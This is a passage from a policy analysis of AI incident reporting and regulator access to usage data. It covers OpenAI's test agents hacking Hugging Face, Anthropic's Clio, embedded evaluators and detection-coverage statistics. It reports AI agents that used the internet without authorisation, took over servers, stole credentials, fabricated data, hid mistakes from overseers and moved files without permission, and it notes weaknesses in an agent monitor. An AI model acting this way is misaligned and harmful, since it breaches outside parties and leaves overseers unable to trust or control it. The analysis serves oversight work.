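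- **The event showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest condition to meet, because a theft of data and code from one company is a long way from the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage that the law has in mind.

Arnold and Llerena object that regulators would often need a full investigation to know whether an event meets these conditions, when the report is meant to start that investigation. A developer that is unsure can reasonably decide not to report. New York's law would have left the same doubt if it had been in force.

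The EU's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property. The agents took private code, credentials and some internal data from Hugging Face, which could plausibly qualify. Bastians and Herbosch argued that the AI Act covered the breach.

OpenAI's notice to the AI Office does not prove that they are right, because a company may notify a regulator as a precaution. OpenAI had good reason to be cautious, since the AI Office was due to gain enforcement powers about three weeks after the breach.

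The EU's answer might also have been different if OpenAI had been testing only the research model, which it did not intend to release. Most of the activity came from that model, but agents running on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, took part too. The AI Act excludes some models that a company uses only for research, so a breach by the research model alone would have been easier to leave unreported.

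No AI incident law in force in 2026 appears to have required Anthropic to report the police tip or the visa applications. Nobody was hurt, and the police tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that may not count as a frontier model under SB 53. Data breach laws would also do little in cases like these or the Medicare portal case, because they usually require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, and it can't report one it does not know about.

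The bills before Congress might have given the government some warning of the Hugging Face breach. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over an internal server. If Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act had been in force, with its rules complete, and had covered that discovery, the seven-day deadline for reporting it would have fallen on 12 July, in the middle of the breach. Under the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule, the deadline would have been 8 July, the day agents got back onto the internet.

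The unauthorised internet use in late May would have been a more useful warning. If OpenAI had reported it under Moran's bill by early June, the Commerce Department would have known about it more than a month before the breach. But officials would still have had to recognise its importance among many similar reports, which OpenAI's own staff failed to do despite having far better access.

### Incidents before release

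The known incidents arose mostly in testing and training, so a duty that began only when a product went on sale would have missed most of them. It would have missed even cases where the model was already on sale, because the developer was running it in a test and had no customer or deployer to monitor it. Even so, the victims were outside organisations that had not agreed to take part.

One reason is that developers often switch off safeguards during these tests to find out what a model can do. OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it about its own products after the event.

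The transcripts in Anthropic's wider search came largely from testing and training, so the search was unlikely to find much that had happened to customers. The small number of known incidents among customers is therefore weak evidence that agents in public use are safer.

### What outside investigators could not examine

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to study how the agents behaved, and they published a 91-page analysis. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July.

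Those dates exclude most of the evidence about whether OpenAI could have prevented the breach. The unauthorised internet use in May, the decision in June to let the test continue and the compromised server in early July all came before them, and the alert on 19 July and the conversations with Hugging Face came after. OpenAI described these events in its own report, but METR and Redwood were not asked to check it. Much of the most important evidence in the NTSB's investigation of the collision near Washington came from years before the crash.

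The security company CrowdStrike also helped OpenAI, working for OpenAI's outside lawyers. In the United States, legal privilege can cover this kind of work, so a regulator that asked for it might not receive all of it.

The voluntary reports were still much more informative than the brief report SB 53 requires would have been. In July Arnold and Llerena listed open questions, such as how OpenAI had detected the breach and whether there had been similar incidents before. OpenAI answered both in a 37-page report on 26 August, 36 days after it first took responsibility. But a regulator could not have relied on getting those answers, because OpenAI was free to leave them out.

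Whatever the AI Office learned would not automatically have reached officials in the United States, where both companies are based. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act allows the EU to share confidential information with other countries only under confidentiality agreements.

### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI announced a framework for reporting "misalignment", which Wheatley describes as a gap between what an AI system does or aims at and what people intend or value. At the same time it disclosed six more incidents, in which agents had made up data, hidden mistakes from the people overseeing them, and moved files onto the public internet without permission. All six had been discovered in the previous six months, while the systems were still in development.

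The definition is much broader than those in the incident laws because it does not require harm. An agent that hid a mistake from its supervisor would count, even if the supervisor found it a minute later. Regulators want to hear about near misses like this, but SB 53 would rarely require a developer to report one.

But a broader definition leaves the company with more to decide. Agents probably depart from their instructions in small ways very often, and OpenAI cannot publish a full account of each case. Under its own standard, OpenAI decides which cases to report, how soon and in how much detail. It can also change the standard, and no regulator can fine it for breaking its own rules. Readers can't tell whether the six incidents were the worst, typical or the easiest to explain.

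OpenAI's staff can also misjudge an incident in good faith. On 27 June they knew that agents were communicating in a way nobody had planned, and they let the test continue. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not yet appreciate the significance of this in early July. A reporting standard that relied on the same people to recognise a serious case would probably have produced no report then.

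OpenAI said that decisions about the future of AI should rest on evidence that people outside the leading companies can examine. To examine these six incidents properly, outsiders would need to know how many cases OpenAI considered, how it chose among them and how many test runs it searched. They would also need other companies to count incidents the same way. Anthropic's October report sorted its incidents into four categories of its own, including submitting sensitive forms and working around limits on access to data, so adding its cases to OpenAI's would not give a meaningful total.

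## Usage data that AI developers hold and proposals to share it

A regulator needs usage data to turn a count of incidents into a rate, and the companies that develop AI models or run them for others hold most of it. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published research on how people use their chatbots, and this research shows roughly what a developer can measure.

### What a developer can see

A developer knows most about the people who use its own app. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) draws on OpenAI's records of each user's daily message count, country of registration, subscription plan and approximate age. The developer also has the text of the conversations and can tell when a model used tools. In October 2024 Anthropic released a model that could operate a desktop computer, and its staff then studied a large sample of the conversations in which the model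 had done so (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024).

Software monitors scan conversations for forbidden uses and raise alerts, but the number of alerts depends on how accurate the monitors are. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's monitors often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and that they wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses during three weeks of testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents.

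Chatterji and colleagues expect OpenAI's count of ChatGPT users to exceed the number of people using it, because some people have two accounts and others use it on two devices without logging in. Dividing incidents by this count would therefore understate the rate per person.

### What a developer cannot see

Much of the use of AI models happens in other companies' products or on other companies' servers, where the developer has a poorer view.

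| How people use the model | What the developer can usually see |
|---|---|
| In the developer's own app | Accounts, volumes, conversations, tool use and alerts |
| In a customer's product, with the developer running the model | The customer's account and the requests its software sends, but not who the end users are or what happens to the answers |
| In a customer's product, under a zero-retention contract | Volumes, but no stored conversations to search later |
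| On a cloud company's servers | Little, because the cloud company handles the requests |
| On the user's own computer, from published weights | Nothing, unless the user shares it |

If a bank builds an agent on a developer's model and lets it pay suppliers, the developer may see the agent's requests to use a payment tool, but only the bank knows the spending limit and whether the money left the account. A regulator investigating a wrong payment would need records from both.

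Under a zero-retention contract, the developer agrees not to keep the customer's requests or the model's answers. Tamkin and colleagues note that Anthropic excludes organisations with these contracts even from its safety searches. Many of the customers who insist on such terms probably have sensitive data, so developers may hold the fewest records of some of the uses that matter most to a regulator.

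### How Anthropic's Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic built Clio to learn what people do with its Claude chatbot without having staff read their conversations. Suppose a woman asks Claude to help her write to the employer that has just dismissed her. Clio would process the conversation roughly as follows:

1. An AI model writes a short summary, such as "asks for help with a letter disputing a dismissal". Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other private details. Clio also records simple facts such as the language and the number of messages.
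2. Another model converts the summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of clusters. It assigns each summary to the nearest of several centre points, moves each centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats until the clusters settle.
4. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
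5. A model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and description, again without private details.
6. A model checks the descriptions, and Clio removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.
7. A model arranges the clusters into broader categories, so that an analyst can start with legal help and work down to employment disputes.

Step 4 needs both minimums because one man's 500 conversations about his rare illness could pass a minimum number of conversations, and the cluster would then describe a single patient. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from systems like Clio, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum. Anthropic also treats information about very small groups, such as a business with 15 staff, as private.

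The researchers tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations that Claude wrote on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 84% on a similar set about harmful topics. Real conversations may be harder to sort, since Claude models both wrote the artificial ones and sorted them. However, staff checked 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. In a separate privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, none of the final clusters contained private information.

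Tamkin and colleagues estimated that the process costs $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, so cost alone is a weak reason for a developer not to produce such figures.

Clio's privacy rules limit what a regulator could learn from its results. If 30 conversations in a million were about poisoning someone, a minimum of 50 conversations would remove them. For its own safety work, Anthropic therefore switches off the minimums and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic found a network of automated accounts using Claude to generate search-engine spam this way. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so staff reading them one at a time would probably have missed the network.

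### How OpenAI studied ChatGPT

Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. Software removed personal details, and no researcher read the messages. A model then assigned each message to one of 24 categories the researchers had chosen in advance, such as translation or computer programming, using up to ten earlier messages for context.

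To compare people in different occupations, the researchers also had an outside vendor combine ChatGPT records with employment data from public sources for about 130,000 users. The vendor did this in a data clean room, where neither side can see the other's records. It approved only analyses that reported on groups of at least 100 users, and deleted the employment data afterwards. This resembles the distributed queries that the FDA sends through Sentinel, except that the queries came from a developer's own researchers.

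Clio can reveal uses that nobody expected, while fixed categories make it easier to compare months or companies. To calculate rates, a regulator would mainly need fixed categories, but it could use something like Clio to find missing categories.

By June 2025 people were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans, up from 451 million a year earlier, and the share unrelated to work had risen from 53% to 73%. Practical guidance, writing and searches for information made up about 77% of conversations. Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, but at the June 2025 volume that would be about 50 million a day.

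In Anthropic's first Clio study, web and mobile app development was the largest category in a million Claude conversations, at just over 10%. Chatterji and colleagues found that programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, and they compare this with 33% in a later Anthropic study that used Clio. But the 33% covers only work-related conversations. Technical help, which includes programming, made up just over 10% of ChatGPT's work messages in July 2025. Claude still seems to attract more programmers, but the difference is much smaller than 4.2% and 33% suggest.

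Neither study is a good source of safety rates. OpenAI's study excluded business plans, users under 18, users who had opted out of sharing messages for training, deleted conversations and banned accounts. These choices are reasonable for an economic study, but they remove children and the users most likely to have misused the product. Anthropic's published results also omit business customers, who probably run many of the agents that can do the most damage. OpenAI's October 2025 figures on suicidal conversations were more useful for safety, but the company has no obligation to update them.

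### Counting rare harms

Automated classifiers can produce badly wrong rates for rare events. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 goes seriously wrong, and a classifier catches every such case but also flags 1% of harmless conversations. In a million conversations, it would flag 1,000 real cases and 9,990 false ones, so the measured rate would be about eleven times the true rate.

The developer could correct the figure by having people read a sample of the flagged conversations, but Anthropic and OpenAI designed their methods to keep such reading to a minimum. Chatterji and colleagues tested their classifiers on WildChat, a public set of conversations that users had agreed to share. This protects ChatGPT users' privacy, but people who agree to publish their conversations may write differently from people who expect privacy. A regulator that relied on a classifier would probably need someone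 to read some private conversations.

### The proposal to link three kinds of data

Stein and colleagues argued in 2024 that governments should collect three kinds of data about AI systems in use and connect them. The first describes which industries and products use a model. The second describes what people do with those products, and the third covers incidents and wider effects on society. Their list of possible data includes these examples:

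| Kind of data | Example | What a government could do with it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model integration and usage | Requests by industry | Find industries that depend heavily on a few models | May show competitors where the gaps in the market are |
| Model integration and usage | Minutes of downtime a month | Reduce the harm from outages | Competition already gives companies a reason to avoid downtime |
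| Application usage | Purpose of requests, such as therapy or screening CVs | Decide which uses to regulate first | May show competitors where the gaps in the market are |
| Application usage | How much a product uses tools such as a web browser | Judge how far it could act on its own | The choice of tools may be a trade secret |
| Application usage | Anonymised chats from users who consent | Study failures of safeguards and over-reliance on AI | Privacy risks, and volunteers may not be typical |
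| Impact and incidents | Incident reports | Prevent the same failure from happening again | Cost, and the difficulty of defining an incident |

If older applicants complained about three employers that use different recruitment products, the complaints alone might look like three separate problems. But if usage data showed that all three products screened CVs, and integration data showed that they ran on the same model, a regulator could ask the model's developer to look for one cause. The regulator could also estimate how many other applicants the fault might have affected.

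Matching the records is the main difficulty. Stein and colleagues suggest that agents carry identifiers showing which developer is accountable, but they say little about how to link data on ordinary products. AI companies would need a common format, as insurers in Sentinel have.

No government appears to have adopted the whole proposal. The incident rules of the EU, California and New York cover part of the third kind of data but do not require regular usage figures. California's yearly count of crisis referrals by companion chatbots will add only a little. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, which gives some information on integration, though firms may not know what AI their staff use.

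Stein and colleagues also suggested extending the voluntary agreements under which US and UK government institutes test AI models, so that they cover data from systems in use. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes joint tests of the company's safeguards and of an agent already on the market, but does not mention sharing usage data.

### Counting agents' tools from public sources

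A government can learn something about usage without asking companies for data. For *How are AI agents used?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute studied about 177,000 published tools for AI agents. The tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect an agent to other software, such as a calendar or a database.

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads in a study of public collections of AI agent tools from November 2024 to February 2026. The proportion of "action" tools, which can change something outside the agent rather than only read information, rose from 27% to 65%. A regulator could use this trend to decide where to look first, since an agent that can delete files or send payments can do more direct harm than one that only reads information.

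Public tools are an imperfect guide to use, because someone may download a tool and never run it, or download it once and run it thousands of times a day. Software development may be overrepresented because programmers often share their work openly, and the study leaves out tools that banks and hospitals build for themselves. It also could not measure how often agents misused the tools. Even so, a regulator could repeat the study every month without a new law and use it to check what companies report. If action tools were spreading quickly and a developer said its agents rarely used them, the regulator could ask the developer to explain the difference.

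### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. The first arrangements differ a good deal.

Anthropic announced in October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic has also encouraged staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

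Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. It plans three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest need its permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in that tier while it reviews part of Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors in November. The main source for the terms is *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, in which the blogger thezvi quotes the companies' announcements.

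| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; it can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
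| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest training run based on trial and reward | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; it cannot publish results about models that are only in internal use |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

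Thezvi welcomes the OpenAI agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of them is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety rules. OpenAI calls this a first phase, and a second Transluce assessment with broader access is due in early 2027.

Staff may also hesitate to talk to evaluators after seeing colleagues lose their jobs, even if the dismissals were for other reasons. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

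### On-site access and data sent to a regulator

An on-site evaluator can follow up a strange result by questioning the engineer who ran the test or by running another one, while an official who receives a report can only ask for more information and wait. The evaluator can also notice things that a reporting form doesn't cover, such as a monitor that staff had switched off.

But neither company's arrangement gives a regulator usage data, and the evaluators will learn little about public use. Their reports will also be hard to compare because each covers different questions on different terms. If companies regularly reported figures in a standard format, a regulator could compare them and follow changes over time, although it would see only what it had asked for.

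Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors at the largest banks. Those inspectors work for the regulator and banks cannot choose them, whereas Anthropic chose METR, which has no power to demand a record or halt a model. US banks must also file standard financial reports every quarter, whether or not they have an inspector on site.

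On-site access does not solve the problem of volume either. The three outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face breach spent six days at OpenAI and had too much material to read. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, although they judged the agents much less reliable than human researchers, according to Mother Jones. A regulator that collected raw logs from several developers would have far more to read.

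## The data a continuous AI supervisor would need

None of the reporting systems for aircraft, drugs, cars or AI would give a regulator all the data it needs to supervise AI continuously. They differ most in whether reporting is mandatory, whether the data include exposure (how much the product is used), and how the regulator may use the data.

| Regime | Who sends data | Duty | Exposure data | Who holds the data | Who may see them | Permitted use |
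|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS (confidential aviation reports) | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others | Voluntary | None | NASA | Anyone, once NASA has removed identifying details | Safety lessons; no FAA enforcement except over accidents and crimes |
| ASIAS (pooled airline data) | Airlines, their staff and the FAA | Voluntary for airlines | Flight recordings and radar tracks | MITRE | Participants see totals and their own data | Safety across the system, never punishment |
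| FAERS (drug side effects) | Drug makers, doctors and patients | Mandatory for makers only | None | FDA | Anyone, without patients' names | Warnings, label changes and other regulation |
| Sentinel (health records) | Insurers and health systems | By agreement | Number of patients and time on each drug | Each insurer or health system | FDA sees summary results | Drug safety studies, which can lead to label changes |
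| NHTSA's crash order | Carmakers and robotaxi companies | Mandatory | None | NHTSA | Anyone, except for details that companies keep secret | Finding defects and enforcing safety law |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable models | Mandatory, but in practice not yet for high-risk systems | Only on request | National authorities and the AI Office | Authorities; no duty to publish | Corrective measures and enforcement |
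| California and New York | Developers of the largest models | Mandatory, in New York from January 2027 | None | A state office | Officials; California will also publish a yearly summary | Public safety and enforcement |

The mandatory regimes in the table count incidents but do not routinely collect exposure data. ASIAS and Sentinel do supply it, but only because airlines and insurers agreed to share it on terms that stop the regulator from browsing their records. A regulator can also compel companies to report such figures. California requires robotaxi companies to send trip data every quarter, and US banks must file quarterly financial reports.

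NHTSA's reporting rules for automated vehicles do not require mileage, as the agency acknowledges. Yet *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) describes automated vehicles as the one field of AI in which regulators can readily calculate rates, partly because of those rules.

### Five questions for a supervisor

The table lists five questions a supervisor would have to answer repeatedly and the data it would need for each. Detection coverage means the share of actual incidents that a company notices. The intervals are a rough guide, because no AI law yet sets them.

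| Question | Data needed | How often | Totals or single records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the failure rate rising? | Incidents by type, amount of use, detection coverage | Monthly | Totals |
| Which version is responsible? | Version of the model, its safeguards and its tools, with incidents and use for each | At every change, with monthly counts | Totals to spot a problem, single records to find the cause |
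| Do the safeguards hold? | Actions blocked, actions that got past a safeguard, share of activity that nobody monitored | Monthly, and within days of a serious escape | Totals, plus a record of each serious escape |
| Who is exposed? | Use by purpose, industry, country, age group and level of permission | Quarterly | Totals, plus a list of affected customers after a serious incident |
| Did the fix work? | Date of the fix, share of use it covers, incidents and use since then, results of rerunning the failure | 30 and 90 days after the fix | Totals, plus the saved records of the original incident |

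To tell whether the failure rate is rising, the supervisor has to choose a unit of exposure. For AI in hospitals, Santoro suggests three: every output the software produces, every decision in which a clinician responds to its recommendation, and every patient visit during which it is running. Suppose that in one month the software produces 200,000 outputs, clinicians respond to 4,000 recommendations, 1,000 patients visit, and 10 of them come to harm. The rate is 1 in 20,000 outputs, 1 in 400 decisions or 1 in 100 visits. If the hospital then made the software update its scores twice as often, the rate per output would halve even though patients were no safer.

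Decisions are probably the best of these units, because they are where AI can affect a patient's care. However, most hospital record systems don't yet mark the decisions that AI informed. For agents, a comparable unit would be an action that changes something, such as a payment or deletion.

To find which version of a product is causing a rise in incidents, a supervisor needs separate incident and session counts for each version. Suppose a product had 20 incidents in 100 million sessions last month. This month the old version had 18 in 90 million, and a new version had 8 in 10 million. The total rose from 20 to 26, but if the incident rate had not changed, chance alone would produce 26 or more about 11% of the time. At the old version's rate, the new version would have had about 2 incidents, and chance would produce 8 or more only about once in 900 such months. A supervisor that received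 only the total might have waited another month.

A version number will not identify the cause of an incident when several AI systems interact. Fernández Ashman and colleagues cite the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems reacted to one another and erased nearly a trillion dollars in share value within minutes. An incident record therefore also needs to list the other systems involved and the order in which they all acted.

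The evidence on safeguards should come from logs that the agent cannot edit. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, warn that reinforcement learning, which trains models with rewards, gives them incentives to mislead testers and incident investigators. They add that scientists lack reliable ways to minimise this problem. An agent's own explanation of its actions may still be worth reading, but an investigator should check it against the log.

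Developers have only some of the data on who is exposed to their systems. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences. He also argues for breaking down medical figures by race, gender and insurance status, because an acceptable average can hide a high rate in one group. Employers and hospitals are much more likely than the model's developer to have those details.

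Deployers also hear more complaints. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll in which people with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%.

When failures are rare, it takes many sessions to check whether a fix worked. Suppose a company used to notice 0.30 incidents per million sessions. If the fix did nothing, the company would have a 74% chance of noticing no incidents in the next million sessions. That chance would fall to 5% after about 10 million sessions. Rerunning the original failure is quicker, but it only tests for that failure. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests two days after it found that agents had taken over an internal server in July 2026, and its agents were back on the internet within a day.

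### Why detection coverage must accompany the count

A company with poor monitors will notice fewer of its own failures, so it can look safer than a careful competitor. Here is an invented comparison of two companies:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 40 million | 100 million |
| Incidents caught | 12 | 20 |
| Reported rate per million | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Detection coverage | 80% | 40% |
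| Estimated actual incidents | 12 / 0.80 = 15 | 20 / 0.40 = 50 |
| Estimated true rate per million | 0.375 | 0.50 |

Company B has a lower reported rate than Company A but a higher estimated true rate. With so few incidents, the supervisor should not conclude that B is definitely worse. If the true rates were equal, chance would make A look at least this much better about 27% of the time. But it would be a mistake to praise B for its lower reported rate or press A to explain its higher one.

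Similarly, NHTSA warns that car manufacturers differ widely in how much crash data their vehicles can record and transmit. A manufacturer whose cars send no data may learn of a crash only if the owner reports it.

Coverage is hard to measure because nobody can count the incidents that everyone missed. One method is to plant known failures among the activity that the monitors check. If the monitors catch 160 of 200 planted failures, coverage is about 80%, and the true figure is probably between 74% and 85%. The estimate can be too high, because testers can plant only the kinds of failure they have thought of.

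Another method checks the monitors against reports from outside the company. If customers independently reported 10 incidents and the monitors had caught 8 of them, coverage would again be about 80%. With only 10 cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The estimate would also be too high if customers and monitors both tended to notice the most obvious failures.

Regulators can estimate what share of incidents their reporting systems capture when they have enough sources. Wei and Heim cite a study that estimated that the FAA's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added detail to another 7% that someone else had also submitted. An AI supervisor would similarly benefit from several sources,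 even if their reports often overlapped.

### Four design proposals

GovAI's proposal is the most direct response to the agent incidents of 2026. GovAI makes seven recommendations:

1. Require companies to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations when an incident or near miss is serious enough.
4. Make it easier to trace an action to a particular agent.
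5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

Wei and Heim studied nine US industries in which failures can be dangerous, including nuclear power, rail and healthcare. They set out seven choices that any reporting system has to make:

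- whether its goal is learning or accountability
- who sends and receives the reports
- whether it covers safety, security or people's rights
- how close an event must come to causing harm
- whether reporting is compulsory
- whether reporters can stay anonymous
- what happens after a report arrives

They don't recommend a single answer to each. They mainly warn that systems rarely achieve both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine are less likely to voluntarily report a mistake.

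This warning applies to GovAI's list, which combines safe harbours with investigations and checks on whether a company has fixed the fault. A safe harbour can coexist with these if it limits only the penalty and leaves the duty to fix the fault in place, as the FAA's waiver does for pilots. But a company might still expect the investigation to be burdensome. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for learning and accountability, which would let an engineer report to a body like NASA while her employer reported to the regulator.

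However, a trusted host does not guarantee reports. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for railway staff, modelled on ASRS, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies had joined, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be much more willing to join, because they compete so fiercely.

Gailmard and colleagues, who would make companies report only a few severe events at first, disagree with GovAI about near misses. Under their proposal, agencies would review the definitions regularly, and some rules could expire unless lawmakers renewed them.

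Their plan to use existing agencies would draw on each one's knowledge of its industry, but splitting the reports among agencies could hide a fault that appears in several industries. In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies already impose at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. Wei and Heim suggest a better model, the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of both oil spills and railway accidents and passes each one to the right agency. An AI equivalent would at least give companies one place to send reports. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI told Australia about the breach of the country's Medicare portal a month after discovering it, by emailing a general public inbox.

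Matias and Zhang, who wrote for New York's policymakers, question whether the largest developers are the right companies to cover. New York's law selects models by the computing power and money used to develop them, but officials can learn little from these measures about how much freedom an agent has or which tools it uses. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer of a downloaded model cannot see such an attack, so Matias and Zhang want companies across the supply chain to report. They also propose cheaper ways to report and strong rules on conflicts of interest.

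Asking every firm that runs AI agents for regular figures would bring in thousands of small firms, few of which could measure their own detection coverage. It would be more practical to ask for regular figures only from firms whose agents can move money, change important records or affect someone's health, and to ask the rest only for reports of severe incidents. The supervisor would still miss most people who run a model at home, and would have to rely on reports from victims and security companies for those cases.

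None of these proposals fully solves the exposure problem. Gailmard and colleagues list the lack of usage statistics as an unresolved limitation of their design. GovAI's seven recommendations do not include regular reporting of usage figures.

### Near misses and overload

Near misses are useful because there are so many of them. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that ratio, 20 harmful incidents a year would come with as many as 6,000 near misses, and AI agents may produce far more.

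Overload is a reason to send most near misses as totals. Suppose a developer's agents carry out 50 million tasks a month and its safeguards block 5,000 actions. If 50 of these got past at least one safeguard before another stopped them, and 2 of the 50 could have caused serious harm, the developer could send:

- the total of 5,000, broken down by type
- a short standard record for each of the 50
- a full report, with logs, on each of the 2

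The supervisor would have 52 items to read and could ask for a random sample of the rest. The sample matters because the developer decides which actions were serious, and OpenAI's staff misjudged several early signs of the Hugging Face breach. The supervisor should expect the total to rise when a monitor improves, and should not penalise the developer for the increase.

Clear definitions matter as much as the volume of data. Wei and Heim describe state laws that did not require companies to report a theft of encrypted data, so companies stayed silent even when the thief had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. An AI law that exempted "contained" test incidents could leave a similar gap, because a developer could call an incident contained while an agent still held another company's passwords.

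### Staff, tools and authority

A supervisor needs people who can tell a serious failure from a routine one. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, had a budget of $10 million for the 2024 financial year, when Amazon was investing $4 billion in Anthropic. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a voluntary national hub for AI incident reports would cost $10–25 million a year. The proposed hub would ask for as little information as possible to encourage companies to report. A body that also collected usage figures, tested monitors and inspected records would almost certainly cost more.

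Tracking even a short list of totals creates work for a supervisor. Suppose it expects 12 incidents a month from a product and investigates whenever there are 20 or more. If the underlying rate hasn't changed, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 2% of months. With 50 such figures to track, the supervisor would have roughly one false alarm a month. The rule would catch a doubling of the incident rate in its first month about 82% of the time. A lower threshold would catch problems sooner but give staff more false alarms to investigate.

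The supervisor and the companies also need common formats and adequate logs. NIST plans to extend its guidance on incident response and log management to AI, but MeriTalk reports that the agency has set no deadlines. Participants at a NIST workshop noted that prompts and records of tool use can help investigators but may contain sensitive information.

Finally, someone must have the authority to ask further questions and order changes. The EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. California officials said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold in their state's incident law, so that law did not require OpenAI to report it.

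Federal arrangements in the United States are still taking shape. At its first formal meeting, the White House task force asked Emil Michael, a senior official in the Department of War, to work out how AI companies should report breaches and other incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A defence official may be well placed to assess an AI agent that hacks into other companies, but would need help from other agencies to judge whether a recruitment tool discriminates or a chatbot endangers its users.

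## Privacy and commercial objections to regulator access

Most of the data a regulator would need are totals, which contain nothing that users typed. But finding the cause of a serious incident usually requires the logs, which can include what users typed. Competitors can also learn from totals where a company is doing well. Businesses and civil liberties groups have fought similar demands from other public bodies, sometimes successfully.

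### Private conversations

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, but US law does not treat a chatbot as a confidant. TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree* describes a criminal case in which Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's conversations with Claude. It also reports that Florida authorities charged a woman in October 2026 after Anthropic's software flagged her conversations for staff to review and the company contacted the police. If a government agency could read the logs too, people might stop asking about suicidal thoughts, abuse or illness. They would then lose any help they were getting, and the regulator would no longer get the evidence it wanted.

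One reply to the privacy objection is that strangers already read some users' conversations with AI systems. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that outside firms review millions of conversations without users' consent. A regulator that read a few hundred conversations a year would add little to this exposure. But a government, unlike a company's contractors, can prosecute people, and users can't leave it as they could leave a company. A regulator would therefore still have to show why it needed to read a particular conversation.

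### What happened to ChatGPT's logs

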